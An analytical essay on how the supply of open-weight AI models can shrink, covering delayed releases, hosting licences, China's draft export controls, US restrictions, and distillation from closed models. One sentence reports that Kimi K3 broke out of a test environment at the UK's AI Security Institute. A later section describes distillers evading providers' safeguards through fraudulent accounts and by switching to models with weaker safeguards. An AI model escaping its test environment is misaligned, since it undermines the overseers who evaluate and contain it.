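A developer can release less without stopping entirely, as Meta and Alibaba have done. The simplest way is to keep its best model closed and publish a weaker one. OpenAI, Google and Meta all do this, releasing either a smaller model such as Glimmer or a large one that a closed model has already surpassed. When the dominant actor is the one releasing models this way, it always has a better model than the one it gives its opponents.

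Delay can have the same result. Suppose a developer launches a new flagship every four months, and each one equals the best closed model in the world on the day it launches. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, its newest open model is never more than four months behind the frontier. If it waits until the next flagship is ready, its newest open model is four months behind on the day the weights come out and eight months behind just before the next weights do. The developer publishes as many models as before, but the lag is always four months longer.

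Delays have ranged from days to months. Moonshot held back the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for eleven days. As of late November, Z.ai had not published the weights of GLM-5.4 because it wanted to finish its safety work. In August Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within "the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), and took more than nine weeks to release them. Some delay is reasonable when a developer has found a problem, but outsiders can't tell whether the developer is fixing it or quietly dropping the release, at least until the promised date has passed.

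Later releases can show which motive mattered more. If Meta is holding back Muse Wonder for safety, it should publish the weights once it has adequate safeguards, even if Muse Wonder is still its best model. If the reason is commercial, it will probably wait until it has a better model to sell.

The EU's AI Act gives developers slightly more incentive to release small, freely licensed models like Glimmer than to release flagships. As TechCentral.ie explains, the Act excuses developers of truly open-source models from some documentation duties, unless a model poses systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole.

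### Licences that restrict hosting

A developer can publish its best model on time and still keep some control through the licence. The licence mainly constrains companies that host the model, because they are easy to find and have contracts and money to lose. It is harder to enforce against other users, such as the foreign soldiers Meta could not stop from using Llama.

The terms for the largest open models have become stricter:

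| Model | Who faces extra conditions | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users when the model came out | Ask Meta for a licence |
| Kimi K2.6 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models and have over $20 million in yearly revenue | Sign an agreement with Moonshot |
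| Muse Spark Open | Companies with over $20 million in yearly revenue that want to sell access to the model | Sign an agreement with Meta |

Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 affected only a few giant companies, while the revenue threshold for Muse Spark Open covers every large cloud provider. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business above the threshold must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before it offers the model, or outputs derived from it, through an API. Revenue from affiliated companies counts toward the threshold, so a large host can't avoid it by setting up a small subsidiary. Researchers and small start-ups can use the model for free, and the licence lets people distil smaller models from it.

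Such terms can encourage releases, because Moonshot and Meta lose less money by publishing their models if they can charge the companies that host them. These fees may also explain why most hosts of Kimi K3 charged the same price as Moonshot, since a host that pays Moonshot has less room to undercut it. But the fees also mean that these models put less pressure on prices than freely licensed ones.

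The bigger problem for open weights as a check on power is that Meta can refuse to sign. A refusal would cut off many people who depend on hosts, while anyone with enough hardware could keep running the model. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as a model for two Mac Studio desktop computers with about a terabyte of combined memory, which is enough for 816 billion weights if each is stored in one byte instead of two.

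Some of Meta's earlier licences also let it end a user's rights. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Meta can do this under the Llama 3 licence after any breach, and the user must then delete the model and everything derived from it. If the same clause applies to Muse Spark Open, Meta could require a company that broke the terms to take down a product built on the model.

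Muse Glimmer is much safer in this respect because Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial hosting and gives users a copyright licence that Meta cannot revoke. Meta gave users the most legal freedom with Glimmer, its smallest Muse model, set conditions on hosting the larger Muse Spark Open, and did not publish Muse Wonder.

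## How governments can order releases to stop

A government order can simultaneously stop every developer in a country from publishing weights, even those that would otherwise have continued for years. China's government could reduce the supply of open models the most, because Chinese developers make most of the strongest ones. In October 2026 it proposed requiring a licence to release the largest open models.

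### China's draft export catalogue

Since 2001 China's Ministry of Commerce has regularly revised a catalogue of technologies that companies may not freely export. The catalogue has two parts, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the 2025 edition. Companies may not export technologies in the first part at all, and they need a licence to export those in the second, which is much longer. When the ministry added battery technologies in 2025, its spokesperson defined technology export as a transfer from China to abroad through trade, investment or technical cooperation, according to HK01's *商務部：限制出口電池正極材料製備等技術*. Nothing physical has to cross the border, so sending model weights abroad can count as an export.

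On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue. Twenty-three of them concern AI, and the rest solar power and biomedicine. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts 6 of the AI entries as prohibited and 17 as restricted.

The prohibited entries include large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law, and AI that writes and mutates malicious code. They also include high-performance agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) designed mainly to work in critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The restricted entries include AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, the design of advanced AI chips, and the core technology of the most capable large models.

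That last entry covers the finished weights, important checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, architecture design, and techniques for training a model or running it efficiently. A Chinese developer could therefore need a licence to send its software for running a model quickly to a foreign partner, even if the partner had already downloaded the model.

The additions were only a proposal, but from the same day companies had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. It also applies to exports that had begun before 16 October but were not complete. Companies must report the recipient,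 destination country, purpose and expected price, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim register. It suggests that Beijing wants better data on exports before deciding which ones to license. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that registering is not the same as getting permission, but the ministry now learns of a covered release before it happens, which gives officials a chance to object.

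The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 17 November, the law firm still described the additions as a draft, and Bloomberg still called them a proposal. At that point developers had to register their exports, but the new licences did not yet exist.

### Any one of three thresholds is enough

Press reports disagreed about which large models would need a licence. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes a restriction on models that are trained on "important data" and also either have at least 2 trillion parameters (weights) or rank among the world's top ten. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists models trained on important data and models above the technical thresholds as two separate groups. If the first version were right, a developer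 could avoid the controls by not training on important data, and the controls would matter much less for open weights.

The second version is right. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, who work from the Chinese text, explain that the draft has one control for models trained on important data and another for the core technology of large models. Under the second control, a model needs to meet only one of three conditions:

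1. Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its capability is at a "global leading level", which the draft defines as a place in the global top ten.

ChinaTalk reads the draft the same way. The ministry's questions and answers, which IT之家 reproduced in full, do not mention important data, so they do not support the narrower version. A model trained only on public web pages would still need a licence if it were big enough.

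The important-data control also has exceptions. A model is exempt if anyone could lawfully obtain the data from public sources. It is also exempt if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided that the data did not substantially improve the model's ability to do core research in the field it came from, the developer took the necessary safety measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its output. The law firm warns that a model that qualifies for these exceptions can still fall under the control on large models.

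The computing threshold does not yet restrict anyone in China. ChinaTalk, citing estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had crossed it by 20 October and that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the limit. Chinese developers are short of chips and often use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each token.

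A rule of thumb shows how much this design saves. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for every token of text. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has, as its name indicates, 2.4 trillion weights, of which 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the total was about

6 × (95 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

If all 2.4 trillion weights had been active, the same training would have taken about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the threshold. A limit on computing alone would therefore not cover China's largest models, but the limit on size does.

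By ChinaTalk's count, only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 had more than 2 trillion parameters by October. But several other developers already had models above or near 1 trillion, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion. Developers could also design a model with just under 2 trillion parameters, though the top-ten condition makes that a less reliable way to avoid the rule.

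The top-ten condition is by far the vaguest of the three. The draft lets officials use public rankings from "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, without naming any. The rankings can measure overall performance, skill at a particular kind of work, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. ChinaTalk notes that a model could need a licence because it made the top ten on a single narrow measure. A cheap model of middling ability might qualify because many people use it.

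### How the thresholds apply to three models

Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from the three developers whose models had the most hosts in the November ranking. All three models were public before the draft appeared, so the new rules would not apply to them, but they show how the ministry would probably treat similar models in future.

| Model | 10^26 FLOP | 2 trillion parameters | Global top ten | Licence needed for a similar new model |
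|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Below | Above (2.8 trillion) | Makes no difference | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | Below | Below | Possible on some measure | Depends on the ranking |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below | Below (1.6 trillion) | Possible on some measure | Depends on the ranking |

人民网's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) gave the size of Kimi K3 and called it the largest open model in the world when it came out in July. Its size alone puts it over the limit. 快科技's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026) gave the figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. ChinaTalk reports that no model from DeepSeek or Z.ai has more than 2 trillion parameters.

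Whether a model like GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro needed a licence would therefore depend on which ranking officials chose. On the November scores, neither model's developer comes near the top ten for overall ability if closed models count. But a top ten by usage very likely includes some Chinese models, which have had more traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter than any other country's for 29 weeks in a row, according to the People's Daily article *国产大模型引领全球开源生态* (2026).

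The ministry also promises to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. That is reasonable export policy, since there is little point in restricting what everyone already has. But it means the licence always applies to the newest and strongest models, which matter most for open weights as a check on power because they keep the lag short.

### How the draft treats published weights

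The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so foreign companies could keep using and hosting the Chinese models they already have.

Publishing a new model above one of the thresholds would count as an export and need a licence. The ministry says open-sourcing AI technology would get automatic licences or similar treatment, so a developer could "basically" go ahead as soon as it had filed. In the English version given in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the spokesperson says such exports can proceed upon registration.

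The ministry probably used "open source" to mean open weights. The strict definition, which also requires publishing training data and code, would exclude nearly all Chinese models from the easy route. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote in November that opening a model mostly means opening its weights. It is less clear whether a licence that restricts large hosts, like Moonshot's, would count as open enough.

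The first cases under the interim register went smoothly. On 22 October, within six days of the announcement, a social media account run by the state broadcaster reported that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and then completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media had an obvious interest in calming developers, and the account did not say whether the ministry had asked for any changes.

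A Chinese company would not need a licence to let foreigners use a restricted model without giving them the weights, for example through an API, an app or a website. It could also put lightweight versions on their devices. Installing a restricted model on machines abroad counts as an export, though the company could get an automatic licence if it uses its own cloud.

These rules slightly favour closed models. A developer that publishes its weights has to apply for an export licence and can't be sure that approval really is automatic. It can avoid applying by keeping the weights at home and selling access abroad. This gives developers already inclined to sell access, as Alibaba seems to be with its flagship models, one more reason not to publish.

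Shivam reports that Alex Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, finds it unclear what the fast route's immediate clearance upon filing would mean in practice. Colville also thinks compliance work could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud providers. A host can download published weights without the developer's help, but it may want help to run them well, and a licence like Moonshot's requires large hosts to sign an agreement first. The ministry could regard such an agreement as licensing technology for use abroad.

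A model that falls under one of the prohibited entries cannot get a licence, automatic or otherwise. A developer that used core data in training would presumably have to keep the model in China, even if it wanted to release it openly.

### How Beijing came to control AI exports

China first used the catalogue to control this kind of software in 2020. The Trump administration was threatening to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, and Beijing responded by adding algorithms to the list, according to The Straits Times. This gave the Chinese government a say over the sale.

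A second case involved Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The Ministry of Commerce reviewed the deal, China's economic planning agency then led a security review, and officials used their authority over investment to reverse the sale. ChinaTalk argues that the register's rule on changes of ownership turns the Manus decision into a general policy. In future, officials could use export controls instead, and a company could not escape those by moving its headquarters abroad.

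This matters for open weights because moving abroad would otherwise be the natural response to a ban on releases. Most of a developer's researchers, code and half-trained models are in China, and taking any of them out of the country could itself be an export. The founders could start again elsewhere, but they would lose time and the lag would grow.

The first reports that Beijing might limit open models came in July 2026. Reuters, citing three people familiar with the talks, reported that the Ministry of Commerce had spent a month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The talks also covered models the companies had not yet released, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. Later that month, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training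 Data and Chip Technology* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting AI and chip companies about export controls on models, training data and chip designs.

In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, examined the Reuters report. Two of Reuters's sources said the talks covered both closed and open models, and that any limits might apply only to future models. Webster pointed out that the government already had the regulatory power to limit open releases. He took the absence of limits as a sign that officials did not yet consider the security risks serious enough to justify them.

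Webster said to watch whether developers that used to publish their best models start to keep them closed, and whether open models start to show limits required by the government.

### Chinese models with weaker hacking abilities

Something like the second development happened in November. Recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive hacking abilities and better defensive ones, according to Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson. Tencent reduced the offensive abilities of Hy4 before releasing it, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

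The draft gives developers a strong reason to weaken their models before release. The catalogue lists AI that writes malicious code as prohibited and technology for finding vulnerabilities as restricted. If a general model is too good at attacking computers, officials might decide that it is prohibited, and then no automatic licence would help. Making the model worse at such attacks is an easy way to avoid that dispute.

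But Ding and Anderson do not report that anyone ordered the changes, and the developers had other reasons to make them. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would soon be able to do real harm. In August, two months before the draft, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. The proposal probably encouraged a change that had already begun.

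If Chinese developers remove knowledge of cyberattacks from their open models, the effect on open weights as a check on power is mixed. Fewer criminals could use the models to break into computers, which would weaken one of the main objections to publishing them. But someone under attack from a frontier model may need an open model that understands attacks, as Hugging Face did in July. Without that knowledge, open models may not help the next victim much either.

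It is hard to say how much ability the developers removed. Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat the older GLM-5.3 on ExploitGym. Users can also restore some of the lost ability with further training, though this is harder if the developer left the relevant material out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving it out balances cost and effectiveness well but isn't perfect.

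A government can therefore weaken open models as a check on power without stopping any releases. Lists of open models would look the same, and only tests of the missing ability would show the loss.

### Whether Beijing means to end open releases

The draft and the events around it suggest that Beijing may be preparing to end the release of its best models, with the automatic licences offering only temporary reassurance, or it may be acquiring the power to stop releases without having decided to use it. The columnist Thorbecke takes the second view in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, writing that Beijing is "making clear that it can" shut off the supply.

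Several facts support the first reading. The thresholds are set at the level the next flagship models will reach, so most of the leading Chinese developers will probably need licences within a generation. The ministry spent a month discussing limits on foreign access before it published anything. ChinaTalk also notes that in recent years the catalogue has mainly listed technologies that give China leverage over other countries, such as the processing of rare earths and battery materials. Charles Li, an analyst at the security organisation TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets.

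China may also want to choose who gets its technology. In its questions and answers, the ministry promises to make technology exports easier when they support cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation. The government can favour friendly countries by licensing exports to particular recipients, but anyone can download published weights. If Beijing came to care a lot about rewarding those countries, it would have to keep the weights of its best models off the internet.

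Beijing's actions since October fit the second reading better. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nearly three weeks after the announcement, although the model is well above the size threshold. Tencent published Hy4 the same month. On 21 November the People's Daily celebrated both models and reported a government figure of more than 10 billion worldwide downloads of Chinese open models. A government about to end open releases probably wouldn't have its main newspaper praise them.

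Moonshot's release shows that the ministry let a very large model out while the rules were still a draft, but it is weaker evidence of what the ministry will do once it has the power to refuse. ChinaTalk had pointed out in October that developers had a reason to rush out large models before the rules became final, because anything already public would be exempt. Moonshot had also promised to release the weights by 4 November.

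Webster's point about existing powers also favours the second reading, because a government that wanted to stop releases in 2026 did not have to write a new catalogue first. The draft adds a routine in which developers would file before each large release, so officials would know what was coming. The ministry could then stop a model by declining to issue a licence that it normally grants, without having to announce or explain a ban.

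The second reading is more likely, but it should not reassure people who rely on Chinese models as a check. Beijing has little reason to stop releases while its developers are behind and are gaining users and goodwill by publishing. It would have more reason if a Chinese model took the lead, if criminals used one in a major attack, or if relations with the United States broke down. Other countries might badly need a strong open model in such a crisis, which is also when their main supplier would be most likely to stop releasing models.

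If the final catalogue keeps automatic licences for open releases and clearly specifies when officials may refuse one, the supply of open models would be somewhat more secure than under an unwritten power. A long unexplained delay after a developer registers a model would suggest the supply is less secure, though outsiders might not be able to tell it from an ordinary safety review.

### What the US government can do

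The United States was the first to try to control exports of model weights, but it did not restrict open models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. A Chinese research institute's translation, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), describes the rule as controlling the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models with both civilian and military uses. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP, the same one China later adopted. The department rescinded the rule in May 2025, before any developer had much experience with it.

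The American rule controlled only closed models, so a developer that had published its weights needed no licence for them. The rule protected closed weights from foreign buyers and thieves, but it could not be used to stop a company like Meta from giving a model away. The Chinese draft also leaves published weights free of control, but it requires the developer of a large model to get a licence before publishing the weights.

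In 2026 the US government went further with closed models. Anthropic had already chosen in April to limit its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it could find and exploit software flaws. Shivam reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department directed the company to restrict access to its newer model, Fable 5. A Shenzhen government trade bulletin of 22 June summarised the measure as a ban on foreign parties using two AI models. According to The News International, the US government also limited foreign access to Mythos and asked OpenAI to let selected partners evaluate a preview version of GPT-5.6 first.

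The Shenzhen bulletin of 6 July listed the withdrawal of the order to Anthropic, so the order was in force for less than four weeks. The government could impose the order and then drop it because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls and can refuse customers or readmit them. Officials would have to issue an order about an open model before the developer published the weights, and would have to rely on a forecast of what the model could do.

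In the US, Webster observes, the leading developers don't publish their best models, so nobody has seen whether the government would stop them. He thinks the controls on Anthropic suggest that it might. The American open models of 2026 have also been well behind the best closed models, which gives officials little reason to intervene. Officials might respond differently if Amazon or Meta proposed to publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

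The US government's position matters more if China restricts releases, because most of the remaining strong developers are American. If both governments blocked new releases, the highest-ranked developer still free to publish would be France's Mistral, which was 20 points behind Moonshot in the November ranking.

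## Cutting off distillation from closed models

The supply of open models can also slow down without a government order. Many developers of open models train them partly on the answers of closed models, and the companies that sell those closed models can make the answers harder to collect. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this in 2026. By late November, people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot were telling Reuters that these efforts had slowed both developers.

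### How distillation works

Distillation needs a teacher, usually a stronger model, and a student, which is the model in training. The student's developer goes through four steps:

1. It collects prompts, such as programming tasks or maths problems, that cover what the student should learn.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's working if the teacher shows it.
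3. It throws out the bad answers. It can run a program against tests, compare a result with a known solution, or have another model do the grading.
4. It trains the student to produce the answers that remain.

The last step depends on how much the developer can see of the teacher. Someone who has the weights can read the probability that the teacher gives each possible next token, and can train the student to match it. At each position in the text, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

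L_match = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two models agree on every token.

Someone who has only the teacher's text can't calculate this. They have to treat each token the teacher happened to pick as the right one, and the loss becomes

L_text = −log q(y),

where y is the token in the teacher's answer. Developers use the same loss when they train on text that people wrote.

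Suppose the text so far is "The patient has a fever and a". The teacher gives "cough" a probability of 0.6, "rash" 0.3 and "headache" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the matching loss is 0.6 × log 2 + 0.3 × log 1 + 0.1 × log 0.25 ≈ 0.28. Training on it pushes "cough" up and "headache" down, and leaves "rash" alone because the two probabilities already match. If the student is trained only on the teacher's written answer, "cough", the text loss is −log 0.3 ≈ 1.20, and training pushes "rash" down along with "headache". Over very many answers to the same prompt, the two methods would make the same corrections on average, because "rash" would appear in three answers out of ten, but this takes many more queries.

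Closed developers' services normally return only text, so their customers can use only the simpler loss. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs*, a February 2026 essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, makes this point and suggests that "synthetic data" is a better name for what API customers do. Most of this work is fairly routine, and much of it involves using a strong model to clean and rewrite data they already have. They can also have the teacher grade the student's answers, so that the student learns from a score instead of copying text.

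### What a student can learn from a teacher

Distillation works very well for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the results of distilling DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into smaller Qwen models. AIME and MATH are sets of maths problems, and AIME is much harder than MATH. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
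| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on the easier maths problems but little more than a third of it on the harder ones. The training took only about 4 billion tokens. It also benefited from R1's full working, which customers of a closed model usually can't see.

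Epoch AI warns that good scores like these can mislead, because distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, especially on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Lambert adds that a strong teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, so working out how to use them is a research problem.

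Distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, in which the student model has to learn from its own attempts at a task. A teacher model's transcript shows one good way to do a task, but a student working alone will make mistakes that the teacher never made and needs to practice recovering from them. Lambert notes that producing the attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, so a developer with few chips still has to obtain that power.

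But distillation can help this training get started. Suppose, with invented figures, that a student solves a certain problem once in 1,000 tries. If it makes 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^64 ≈ 6%, so training usually has nothing to reward. If distillation first raises the success rate to one in 20, the chance becomes 1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 96%. Training can also start without distillation, as DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero, an early version of R1 trained with reinforcement learning alone and none of a teacher's reasoning. It worked, but the model's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

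### What Anthropic and the US government reported

The first detailed accusations came in February 2026. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. It also reported that when it launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

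Other American developers made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online forum on national security law. Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

The figures in September were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them:

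| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. The daily averages are each total divided by the number of days in its period, assuming that "May to July" means all 92 days. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high because its period was much shorter.

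The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student model learned. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Part of their traffic therefore went to serving customers, though Anthropic says they also saved answers for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba's campaign looks the most like ordinary distillation, since Anthropic says the company used Claude's written-out reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

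On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the trade site MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies develop models. According to CyberInsider, the agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

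China's government called the claims "unfounded accusations", said distillation is common across the industry, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on AI, according to an AP report relayed by Financial Express. The Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier called similar allegations "baseless". Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI. Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture.

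Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed its counts. The company competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls on China, so it has reasons to present the problem as large. Three government agencies back the accusation in the advisory, but they may have relied partly on what the American developers told them. Even so, the Chinese government's reply that everyone distils doesn't contradict the main factual claim that these companies trained on the outputs of American models without permission.

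### How much data the new safeguards stopped

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. The company's own figure refers to the tokens of Claude's reasoning that distillers extracted, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and claimed that the system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use.

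Developers of closed models defend against distillation by looking for usage patterns that ordinary customers don't produce, checking the identity of suspicious users, and showing a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. They also warn each other about distillation campaigns they have detected. Hiding the reasoning probably hinders distillation the most, because a bare answer to a hard problem gives the student model very little to learn from.

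A 90% cut would leave ten times as much data as a 99% cut. If the fall applied equally to the 190 million exchanges, a 90% cut would leave 19 million, more than Anthropic reported in February, and a 99% cut would leave 1.9 million. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so 1.9 million exchanges would come to between 19 and 48 billion tokens. The set of examples his team used to fine-tune the open model Olmo 3 had 20 billion. The distillers would have to share what was left, and it might contain little reasoning, but the amount alone would not rule out useful distillation.

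Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects on its own service. Its figure would leave out a developer that bought saved conversations from someone else or switched to another company's model. Anthropic reports that Z.ai gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and turned to models with weaker safeguards, including one from another American developer.

### How much open models depend on it

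Anthropic and US officials think Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation. In February Anthropic argued that these developers' rapid advances rest "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that people wrongly read the advances as proof that chip export controls had failed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

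Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to the developers doing it, partly because they have to do their own reinforcement learning and are evidently good at it. He accepts that Anthropic's concern is fair and that the exchanges by MiniMax and Moonshot could have meaningfully improved a model's post-training, but he considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That was reasonable in February, but by July Anthropic counted about 80 times as many from DeepSeek in two weeks.

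Xu (2026) argues in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill* that independent developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek distil because China has no industry that produces training examples. The argument draws on visits to most of the leading Chinese developers. American companies buy their examples from firms that pay engineers and other professionals to write and check them. One Chinese team told visitors that it had tried local suppliers and found the quality poor. Developers inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business instead. Xu concludes that cutting off distillation completely would be a temporary setback, since a data industry is far easier to build than advanced chipmaking machinery.

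Later events have weakened part of this argument. Xu wrote in June, when Anthropic had accused only independent developers, and suggested that the big companies would suffer much less. In September Anthropic named Alibaba as the largest distiller it had measured. Alibaba may still manage without Claude, but it evidently found Claude's answers more useful than what it had in-house, or at least cheaper.

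Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, argues that the narrow gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models makes it much harder to claim that Chinese developers keep up through distillation alone. Chan is right, but few people claim that distillation is the only cause, and even the advisory's word "core" allows for others. The narrow gap also fits both explanations, since a model distilled from the latest American models should end up close behind them, and so should one built independently by a talented team.

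An Epoch AI essay comes closest to estimating how much distillation helps developers with less computing. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considers three ways developers like these two could catch up: inventing better methods, copying other people's methods, and distilling. It concludes that only distillation clearly helps developers with less computing more than those with more. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computing a developer needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. The evidence is thin. For example, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one of several things its developers did.

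Losing a saving of that size can set a developer back by months. Suppose, as assumptions, that distillation cuts the computing a developer needs to a third, and that the computing behind the best models, adjusted for better methods, grows tenfold a year. A developer that lost distillation and found no substitute would then fall behind by a further log 3 / log 10 ≈ 0.48 years, or nearly six months. The best open models were about three months behind in November, so their lag would roughly triple.

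The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Lambert and Xu mostly argue that Chinese AI would not stall without American teacher models, and they are probably right. But a six-month setback could matter a great deal to people who need an open model to defend themselves against a dominant actor. How long the setback lasts depends on how quickly developers find other teacher models, pay human experts, or get enough chips for more reinforcement learning.

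### The delay of GLM-5.5

Z.ai did not release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November as planned, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). One of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai did not immediately comment.

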